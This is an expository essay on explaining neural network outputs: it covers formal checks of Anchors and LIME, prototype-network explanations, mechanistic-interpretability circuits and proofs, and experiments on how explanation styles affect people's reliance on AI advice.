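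A single counterexample refutes a guarantee but not a rule that allows 5% exceptions. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues therefore measured precision directly in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They tested binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or 1, so a logical formula can represent the whole network. A program estimated how many possible inputs met each rule's conditions and how many of those got the stated output. The precision is the second number divided by the first. Anchors had reported an average precision of over 0.99 for 300 inputs from each dataset.

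| Prediction task | Anchors rules with a counterexample (boosted trees) | LIME explanations with a counterexample (boosted trees) | Average gap between reported and counted precision (binarized networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 61.3% | 0.34 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0.13 |
| Rearrest, North Carolina | 99.4% | 94.1% | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% | not tested |
| German credit | 99.7% | 85.3% | not tested |

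For income, a gap of 0.34 means that the counted precision averaged only about 0.65. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original, the gap fell to 0.20 for income, 0.21 for rearrest and 0.08 for loans.

Part of this gap may come from measuring different populations. Anchors fills in the missing features from real records, while the count gives equal weight to every combination of features, including those that never occur. A rule can be right for 99% of realistic records but only 65% of all combinations. The count therefore refutes the reported precision only if the rule is meant to cover every combination.

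Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tried to remove impossible inputs from such checks. Their program looks for rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if someone's relationship is 'husband', their status is 'married'". The solver then ignores unmarried husbands when it searches for counterexamples. They found that this can greatly improve the measured correctness of Anchors, LIME and SHAP. It also shortens guarantees, since an explanation that mentions "husband" no longer needs to mention "married".

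But the new rules are themselves generalisations from cases. A combination may be missing from the training data because it is impossible, or only because it is rare. The solver's proof is valid only if the combination is impossible, so the inductive uncertainty is now in a premise of the deduction. Yu and colleagues make this premise easier to check by showing which background rules each explanation used.

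Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, concedes that some inputs may be impossible but doubts that sampled feature sets can justify people's trust in AI. His doubt is reasonable if someone presents the features as sufficient, since the checks found counterexamples to most of the explanations in four of the five datasets, but it is too broad if the aim is to describe a network's usual behaviour on a known population.

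### Two reliable rules, opposite outputs

Even accurate statistics can support opposite conclusions about the same input. Carl Hempel discovered this problem in the 1960s while developing his inductive-statistical model of explanation. Its arguments have the form:

1. The probability that an F is a G is r, where r is close to 1.
2. This instance is an F.
3. Therefore, with strength r, this instance is a G.

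In Hempel's example, a patient recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Most patients who take penicillin for such infections recover, which seems to explain the recovery. But if the bacteria belong to a resistant strain, the patient also belongs to a group in which most people don't recover. The two arguments support contradictory conclusions even though all their premises can be true, which is impossible for valid deductions.

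The same thing happens in the three-input network. The input (1, 1, 0) has x₁ on and x₃ off. The network outputs yes for 75% of inputs with x₁ on and no for 75% of inputs with x₃ off. Someone who knew only these two rules would have equal support for either output.

Higher precision makes such conflicts rarer. Suppose 1,000 inputs meet condition A and 950 of them get a yes, while 1,000 inputs meet condition B and 950 of them get a no. Any input that meets both conditions must be an exception to one of the rules. Each rule has 50 exceptions, so at most 100 inputs can meet both conditions. With two 99% rules, the limit would be 20. This arithmetic assumes that both figures refer to the same population. Anchors measures each rule on altered versions of one input, so two of its rules can overlap more than this. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that rules with different predictions can apply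 to one input, and they suggest warning the user and perhaps raising the precision target.

Hempel's own solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. If the explainer knows that an instance belongs to a narrower class than F, the probability of G in that class must also be r. Otherwise the explanation must use the narrower class. Hempel made an exception for classes that settle the probability by definition, such as "patients who recovered". For (1, 1, 0), the rule about x₁ fails the requirement because adding the condition that x₃ is off lowers the probability of a yes from 75% to 50%. Adding the condition that x₂ is on then raises it to 100%, and no further information can change it.

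This requirement is very strict for neural networks, because users can often see the entire input. The narrowest class then contains only that input, and a network without randomness always gives the same output for it. The probability is therefore 1 or 0, so only a rule without exceptions, such as a sufficient feature set, can meet the requirement. For a language model that picks words partly at random, some probabilities stay between 0 and 1 even when the whole input is known. A designer who still wants a short rule with exceptions can apply a weaker test by adding each of the input's other features to the rule and reporting any that substantially change its precision.

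### One set of examples, two outputs

Some networks use examples in the calculation itself. A prototype network stores small parts of training images, called prototypes, and compares each patch of a new image with them. The prototypes with the strongest matches serve as the explanation. The network itself uses this measure of similarity, so the user doesn't have to assume that it does. But Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) showed in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that two inputs can have the same explanation of this kind and different outputs.

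Their example is a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network multiplies the strongest match for each prototype by two weights and adds up the results.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Match in image 1 | Match in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
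| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total score** | | | emperor 47, royal 115 | emperor 137, royal 115 |

The strongest match in both images is the royal beak, with a value of 8. If the display shows only this match, both images get the same explanation, but the network labels image 1 "royal" and image 2 "emperor". *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures this problem as a lack of consistency, meaning that inputs with the same explanation get different predictions.

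Soria and colleagues propose repairing the explanation by adding prototypes to the list, strongest match first, until no other output is possible. Every unlisted prototype must then have a match between 0 and the weakest match on the list. With only the royal beak listed, the emperor score could exceed the royal score by as much as 96. The next strongest match in image 1 is the emperor neck patch, at 3. Once it is listed, no unlisted match can exceed 3, and the royal score must be at least 14 higher than the emperor score. The two prototypes together guarantee the label "royal". The neck patch counts against that label, but it belongs in the explanation because its low value limits all the remaining matches.

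Another version of the repair uses distances. If a patch is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from another, the patch can't be close to the other one. In symbols, for a patch z and prototypes p and q,

|d(p, q) − d(z, p)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(p, q) + d(z, p),

where d is the distance. These limits can rule out other outputs without a solver. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extend the approach to networks that compare directions instead of ordinary distances, by using the angle between them.

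A guarantee often requires many prototypes. A typical display shows ten, but the ranked lists needed an average of 25 for cars, 41 for a collection of small photographs and 239 for birds. Only handwritten digits averaged fewer than ten. An earlier bird model in Soria, Chihani and colleagues' *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* needed 427 of its 2,000 prototypes. Wrongly classified images needed longer lists than correctly classified ones, so a long list may be a useful warning sign of misclassification. With the distance method, some wrongly classified images needed every possible comparison between a patch and a prototype.

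The repaired explanation is a deduction about the match values, so it doesn't guarantee that a match called "royal beak" responds to beaks. Soria and colleagues chose such names to make the example readable, and training doesn't produce them. Someone who wants to state the rule in terms of beaks must still generalise from the images that match the prototype.

### Is the generalisation still an abduction?

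Philosophers disagree about whether induction is a separate form of inference. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that a warranted induction is an inference to the best explanation. If every observed A is a B, we may infer that all As are Bs only if this explains the observations better than rival hypotheses do, such as the hypothesis that someone biased the sample. On this view, a person who converts an abductive explanation into a generalisation from cases still has to judge which explanation is most plausible.

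John Josephson argues in "Smart inductive generalizations are abductions", a chapter of Flach and Kakas's *Abduction and Induction* (2000), that a generalisation and the way a sample was drawn together explain the frequencies in the sample. He is answering the objection that "all the beans in this bag are white" doesn't seem to explain why a particular bean is white. His view fits the assumptions above well. If a network labels 100 out of 100 sampled images with a crossbar as 7, the crossbar rule is one explanation, but so are chance, a search that excluded other labels, and a scanner mark shared by all the images. A large sample, random sampling and varied scanners make these three rivals less plausible, respectively.

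Richard Fumerton argued for the opposite reduction in 1980. Someone who sees footprints on a beach infers that a person walked there. According to Fumerton, this inference is reasonable because of an unstated premise, reached by induction, that people have usually caused such footprints. For a saliency map, his view suggests checking how often removing a highlighted region has changed the network's output. The user can estimate from such a record how likely this map is to be right, whereas the map's plausibility alone is weak evidence.

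Flach and Kakas (2000), in *Abductive and Inductive Reasoning*, keep abduction and induction apart, but expect them to be similar enough to combine in practical systems and different enough for the combination to be useful. Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation*, distinguish them by their conclusions. The conclusion of an induction has a wider scope than its premises, while the conclusion of an abduction has more specific information. Following Console and Saitta, they add that one inference can be both.

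There is good reason to keep the two conclusions apart when explaining a network, whatever their ultimate relationship. At (1, 1, 0), x₁ made the difference, although the generalisation that x₁ always gives a yes is false. Exceptions to a rule therefore don't refute a claim about what caused one output, and the overdetermined yes for (1, 1, 1) showed that a rule without exceptions doesn't prove such a claim. Testing the original explanation also requires changing the suspected cause in the original input and running the network again.

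## Can explanations of a network's internal workings be converted?

The explanations discussed so far link an output to parts of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for the cause inside the network. They often propose a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they believe produces a particular behaviour.

In one well-known example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the text "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network in which components called attention heads pass information between words. Researchers proposed that some of its heads detect that "John" appears twice and that others copy the remaining name. If so, the model would predict "Mary", and disabling those heads would make "Mary" less likely. They observed both results and inferred that the heads work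 as proposed. This inference is abductive, because a different mechanism could produce the same two results.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating even the choice of what to look for, such as single neurons or whole circuits, as a hypothesis. They add that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When researchers disable attention heads, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

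### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

For a task with finitely many inputs, anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether understanding a network's mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

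Gross and colleagues inspected one model's weights and found that its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on all 151 models supported this interpretation.

Each proof combines a program C with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a model's weights, and the argument shows that for every model M of this design,

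C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M.

The program's result is therefore a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

Understanding the mechanism reduces the number of cases to check. The head averages over the numbers it attends to, so in the sequence (5, 20, 63, 12), roughly, a mixture of 5 and 20 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest, because the head gives them almost no attention, and assumes the worst case for the group.

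| Cases the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| The same, with small numbers grouped | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The last two rows show that understanding can also tighten a bound with little extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = −y, g = y + z, y lies between 0 and 10, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising f and g separately takes less computation but gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, because it lets y be 10 in f and 0 in g. Someone who knows that g depends mainly on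 y can move g's average over z, which is y, from the second term to the first. The terms become 0 and z, and their separate minima add up to the true minimum of −0.1.

The proof assumes the worst case for everything the interpretation leaves out. A wrong interpretation can therefore only lower the bound, not make it false, whereas a faulty closure assumption can lead to a false conclusion. The uncertainty of the original explanation becomes a gap between the guaranteed and the actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that this gap was smaller in models that fitted the interpretation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

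The proof in the second row also supports deductions about single outputs. If it covers a sequence, the model's answer to that sequence follows from the weights. The proof doesn't establish the model's answers to the roughly 4.7% of sequences it leaves uncovered, although the model gets nearly all of them right.

### How small errors accumulate

The model multiplies several tables of weights to calculate how much attention each number gets. Gross and colleagues could replace the final product with a simple approximation that had a small error. Approximating each table separately would have taken less computation, but they then had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors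 stay small in practice.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a follow-up on compact proofs, limits the error at each layer by

error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10.2. The true error may be far smaller because errors can cancel.

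The follow-up also addresses the need to write each proof by hand. It shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a program trained to describe a network's activity at many layers as a combination of shared features. In tests on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the bounds for the whole model were vacuous, but some for single layers were informative. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. When the crosscoder was trained to avoid such overlaps, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of performance, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. According to the same paper, Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a more detailed account of how networks carry out certain algebraic operations tightened the bound without lengthening the proof.

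### Circuits that provably match the network

Another kind of proof shows that a circuit behaves like the full network, without interpreting what the circuit does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a region around the chosen examples,

where δ is the permitted difference in output and the components outside the circuit have fixed values. They delete components one at a time, as in the search for sufficient feature sets, and use a verifier to check this condition after each deletion.

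For comparison, they ran the same procedure but checked only sampled inputs.

| Images | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the region | Average size, sampled vs proved | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 vs 19.2 filters | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 vs 15.8 neurons | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 vs 29.6 filters | 991 s |
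| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 vs 6.8 filters | 180 s |

Finding a sampled circuit took less than half a second on average. The proved circuits always matched the network and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so omitting a few components was often enough to cause a mismatch.

A single pass of deletions gives a minimal sufficient feature set, but it doesn't always give a minimal circuit. Suppose component A produces the right output, B adds 1 to it and C subtracts 1. Removing only B or only C changes the output, so the pass keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single pass does give a minimal circuit if the guarantee also covers a wide enough range of values for the excluded components.

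These networks classify images. For language models, researchers have proved narrower claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated names. One head attended to the expected word in all 60 test sentences, and the other did so in 36. Zhang and colleagues then let the numbers that represent each word vary by up to 0.0005, less than 4% of the distance to the nearest other word. They could still guarantee which word the first head would attend to most in all 60 sentences, but could do so for the second head in only one. The second head's attention may not shift in the other 59, since the method may be too cautious, but the claim that both heads detect repeated names remains unproved even for tiny changes.

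### Testing circuits on many inputs

Most claims about circuits concern a general behaviour, so researchers usually support them by testing many inputs. In a replacement test, they keep the circuit and replace the values of everything outside it. In a knock-out test, they replace only the values inside the circuit. The new values may be zeros, averages or values from a similar input. For example, a model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Running it on the same sentence with 1901 instead of 1973 gives replacement values that lack the information that the number must exceed 73.

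The two tests can give different results. Suppose the three-input network had two copies of its neuron, A and B, and output yes if either exceeded 0.5. With B set to 0, A alone gives all eight correct answers, so A passes the replacement test. But A fails the knock-out test, because B also gives all eight correct answers when A is set to 0. A test's result can also depend on which new values are used. If B is held at 2, its value for the input (1, 1, 1), the network always outputs yes, and A appears to fail the replacement test.

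Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The probability that the circuit does better must be within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
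- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To measure the effect of irrelevant connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that a program had built to carry out specified instructions, so the correct circuits were known in advance. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

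| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (built in) | passed | passed | passed |
| Calculating a proportion (built in) | passed | passed | passed |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | failed | passed | passed |
| Completing Python documentation | failed | failed | passed |
| Predicting a later year | failed | failed | failed |
| Choosing "Mary" over "John" | failed | failed | failed |

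The last two circuits are from GPT-2 small, and the two above them are from much smaller transformers. About half the connections in the circuit for years, and a fifth of those in the circuit for names, could be removed without making the circuit match the model less closely.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is limited evidence that a circuit meets the ideal, because it means only that the data didn't reveal a departure from it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a poor circuit would pass. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that did much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

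The discovered circuits did better when compared with random circuits. The circuits for years and names matched the model more closely than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. However, for years and names, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the new values came from altered sentences, so a large knock-out effect isn't enough to show that a circuit is right.

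The choice of test inputs also affects which circuit researchers find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly drew new samples from the same data and searched for a circuit each time. They recommend reporting a measure of stability with every circuit because the circuits they found varied so much.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use such variation to decide which components to keep. They delete each example with probability p, search for a circuit among the remaining examples and repeat this many times. A component stays if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits. Its place is then guaranteed, at a chosen confidence level, for any dataset that differs from the original by at most

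r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

additions, deletions or substitutions, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones with the same or better accuracy. The guarantee is that the procedure would choose the same component again, not that the component does what researchers think it does.

### Describing internal features

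Some explanations concern features rather than circuits. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers label a feature by giving a language model texts that activate it and having the model generate a description, such as "legal language". *Position* (2026) calls such a label a property description because it summarises what many inputs have in common. The paper contrasts this with a counterfactual explanation, which compares two nearly identical inputs that produce different behaviour.

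A description of this kind is a generalisation, so it can be tested on new inputs. A second model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. One common score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

A high score may have little to do with the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the test data. If the strongest activity in every test passage fell near the middle, for example, a model could score well by always guessing the middle. Researchers can check for this by giving the scoring model the description of a different feature. If the score hardly falls, the original description contributed little.

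Language models can also learn to describe their own features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of example explanations. The models could then explain features and other computations they hadn't been trained on. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model could, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

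In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models the harder task of explaining the components of 84 circuits. The models observed a component, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by intervening in the circuit. Strong models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, which is the step Peirce called abduction. More of the failures came in the testing that should follow it, from incomplete test plans, errors in code or hypotheses that the tests left unresolved.

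Even a correct description may not apply to the network, because the features belong to the autoencoder, which only approximates the network's activity. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated guaranteed limits on the approximation error when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In GPT-2, the error was substantial at every layer and grew in later ones. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90%. But of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to remain among the strongest after such replacements. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which predicted a different next word in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced a single word.

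### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Inferring that a circuit produces a behaviour because it *would* produce it assumes that no other circuit would do so equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR from simpler operations, such as

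(a or b) and not (a and b), or (a and not b) or (b and not a).

A mechanistic explanation has to specify which operations the network uses and which neurons carry them out. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret its neurons, or start with an algorithm and look for neurons that track its steps, even when they intervene on the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches and counted only explanations with perfect scores.

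A search that began with circuits found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. A search that began with two algorithms found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and sets of neurons, including matches for both algorithms. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another because they gave different operations or placed them in different parts of the network.

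As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

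XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so it is easy to reproduce in many ways. Richer tasks might rule out more candidates, but the results show that passing the usual tests doesn't establish a single cause. The bad-lot objection was that the list of candidates might not include the truth. Here the list is complete, within limits, but thousands of candidates fit equally well. The evidence implies only that one of them is right, and preferring the simplest doesn't narrow them to one.

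Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about larger models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. This evidence suggests that the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism.

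In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) instead varied the method of analysis, using settings from published work. He ran 15,840 analyses of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", and 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so they weren't merely different descriptions of one mechanism. About 48% of the analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers. The circuits still carried some information, since they agreed more often than random circuits of the same size. The two studies used different tasks and varied different things, so both can be right, but neither supports treating one discovered circuit as *the* mechanism.

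Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves its purpose. On this pragmatic view, an explanation should be judged by whether it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, and several incompatible explanations may do both. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

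This reply works well for prediction, as long as the new inputs resemble those in the tests, but less well for control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an intervention that steers one model may fail in another model or setting. Redundancy can also make an intervention fail within a single model. In the network with two copies of the neuron, an explanation that mentions only copy A predicts every answer correctly, but disabling A does not stop the network from answering yes.

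## Do people decide differently with the converted explanations?

People sometimes make different decisions when an explanation takes a different form, but no form has consistently led to better decisions. Most of the experiments changed the content of the explanations along with their form, so it's unclear which change affected the decisions.

The main danger is over-reliance, or following a system's advice when it is wrong. A useful explanation helps people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, while a merely persuasive one makes them agree more with every prediction, including the mistaken ones. Researchers therefore measure how often participants agree with the system separately from how often their final decisions are correct.

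### Agreeing with a network about digits and reviews

In two online experiments published in 2023, Cau and colleagues had 659 people identify handwritten digits and 665 people classify reviews as good, average or bad. Each person made one decision. They saw the image or review, the network's prediction and one of four displays: no explanation, similar examples (inductive), a saliency map or highlighted words (abductive), or a caption or list of word weights (deductive).

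Cau and colleagues also varied whether the prediction was correct and how certain the network was. To measure certainty, they ran each input through the network 100 times with random parts switched off, and counted the prediction as certain if the results varied little. Participants did not see this measure. The researchers chose the predictions so that half were wrong at each level of certainty, although the digit network is normally right about 99% of the time.

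The results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of a correct decision are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A difference of d in log-odds corresponds to multiplying the odds by eᵈ.

When the network was certain about a digit, showing people examples rather than no explanation lowered the log-odds of a correct decision by 1.52, which multiplies the odds by about 0.22. A group that would be right 80% of the time without an explanation (odds of 4) would have odds of 0.88 with examples, or be right about 47% of the time. A group that would be right 50% of the time without an explanation would be right about 18% of the time with examples.

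Captions also lowered the log-odds of a correct decision about these digits, by 1.17. Saliency maps had no significant effect compared with no explanation, but the odds of a correct decision were about four times as high with saliency maps as with examples (a log-odds difference of 1.40). Examples did harm mainly when the network's prediction was wrong. When the network was certain but wrong, examples cut the odds of a correct decision to about an eighth of the odds without an explanation (a log-odds change of −2.09).

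For reviews, the style of explanation did not significantly affect how often people decided correctly, but it did affect how often they agreed with the network, as it had for digits. The table lists the significant changes in the log-odds of agreement, compared with no explanation.

| Display | Digits, network certain | Digits, network uncertain | Reviews, network certain | Reviews, network uncertain |
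|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | +1.34 | +1.30 | not significant | +1.04 |
| Saliency map or highlighted words | −1.23 | +1.66 | −0.90 | +1.62 |
| Caption or word weights | not significant | not significant | not significant | +1.00 |

Agreement with the network can change without any change in accuracy, because half of its predictions were wrong. Someone who follows the network more often, whether or not it is right, gets about as many extra decisions wrong as right.

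Cau and colleagues suggest that examples persuade people because the similar images all belong to the predicted class. If the network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the user sees three 9s that resemble the 4, so the examples support the prediction even when it is wrong. With a network that is right 99% of the time, agreeing with it more often would usually help, but it would hurt in the rare cases where a person could have caught a mistake.

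Saliency maps made people less likely to agree with the network when its prediction was certain and more likely to agree when it was uncertain, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. Participants were probably not reacting knowingly to the uncertainty, since they recognised only about 22% of the uncertain predictions as uncertain. Cau and colleagues offer no explanation for this effect and call for more research.

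The digit results also rest on very few images. Each style had its own eight images, and the network was both certain and wrong on only two of them. About 40 people per style made decisions about those two images. If the two shown with examples were more misleading than the two shown with saliency maps, the examples would look worse for that reason alone. The statistical model had no term for individual images, so it couldn't separate the effect of the explanation style from the effect of the images.

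### Following advice about stocks

The stock study avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning explanation styles to the same predictions. Cau and colleagues had 184 people with little or no trading experience decide whether to buy or sell shares. Each person made four decisions, one with each style of explanation and one without any, and earned a bonus for each correct one. The analysis covered 734 decisions.

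This time participants saw the model's confidence as a percentage. The model was again wrong in half of the selected cases, at both high and low confidence, so someone who always followed its advice would have been right 50% of the time.

At high confidence, people decided correctly 52.5% of the time with the abductive display (the table with coloured cells), 50.5% with rules and 43.0% with examples. Cau and colleagues report some of the agreement rates behind these figures, and the others can be calculated from their regression coefficients.

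| Display, high confidence | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39% | 63% | about 38% |
| Similar trading days | 39% | 53% | 43.0% |
| Coloured table | 46% | 41% | 52.5% |
| Rule | 55% | 54% | 50.5% |

Without an explanation, people followed wrong advice more often than correct advice. They followed wrong advice less often with every kind of explanation, and least often with the coloured table. They followed correct advice most often with the rule, but they followed wrong advice almost as often, which gives a score near 50% when half of the advice is wrong. The coloured table led to a similar score, mainly by helping people reject wrong advice, while the rule mainly helped them accept correct advice.

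Cau and colleagues conclude that, at high confidence, the coloured table and the rule led to better decisions than examples did. But their statistical test compared each style against giving no explanation, not against examples. Each percentage comes from only about 90 decisions. If those decisions were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 43.0% and 52.5% about one time in five.

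When the model's confidence was low, people did best without an explanation, at 52.4%. The coefficients imply about 40% for both the coloured table and the rule, though neither drop was statistically significant. Cau and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the model is confident. That advice suits a model that is more accurate when it is confident, but in this experiment confident predictions were wrong as often as the others.

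### Why results about examples conflict

Cau and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that compared examples with rules. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested the two on nutrition decisions with a simulated AI. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people made significantly more correct decisions with examples than with rules. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues tested the two as support for people managing diabetes. Both persuaded people more than no explanation did. Examples were slightly more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant.

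Examples thus seem to have helped people resist bad advice about food but made them more susceptible to bad advice about digits. The experiments compared examples with different alternatives, though, so the results conflict less directly than they appear to. Buçinca and colleagues compared examples with rules. In the digit study, examples did significantly worse than saliency maps or no explanation, but not significantly worse than captions, the deductive display. The results could both be true if rules and captions also mislead people.

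How researchers choose examples could matter too. All the similar digits had the predicted label, so none could give users a reason to doubt that label. In the stock study, each similar day came with the model's prediction for that day, which could differ from the current prediction. Including exceptions among the examples lets users see where a generalisation fails.

Examples also take more effort to use in some tasks than in others. People can compare two digits at a glance, but comparing trading days means checking five indicators in several rows of numbers. Cau and colleagues suggest that participants in the stock study ignored the examples for this reason. By contrast, the coloured table and the rule showed which indicators mattered.

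Changing the task can reverse which kind of explanation makes people trust the AI more. Buçinca and colleagues also had people predict the AI's output instead of making their own decision. People trusted the AI more with examples when predicting its output, but more with rules when making real decisions. They predicted the output almost equally well with both. Testing whether people can predict a network's output is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they decide well with its help.

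### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

The most serious limitation of these studies is that each form of explanation usually came from a different algorithm and had different content. The effects of the digit displays, for example, could come from the form of inference, the information, the medium, the amount of reading or the quality of the algorithm. In the stock study, only the rule display showed how much the rule's precision depended on each condition, and that number alone might have changed users' decisions.

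Cau and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or correct decisions between the two LIME displays of reviews, which came closest to a true conversion. This fits the idea that form matters little when the content is similar, but it is weak evidence because the two displays explained different reviews and the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

A better experiment would start with one condition that affects the network's output, such as the presence of the words "not" and "bad" in "This movie is not bad". The abductive version would highlight the two words. The deductive version would add the rule that sentences containing both are usually positive, and state how often the rule holds. The inductive version would show randomly chosen sentences that contain both words, each with the network's label, including any exceptions. All three would explain the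 same output in terms of the same two words.

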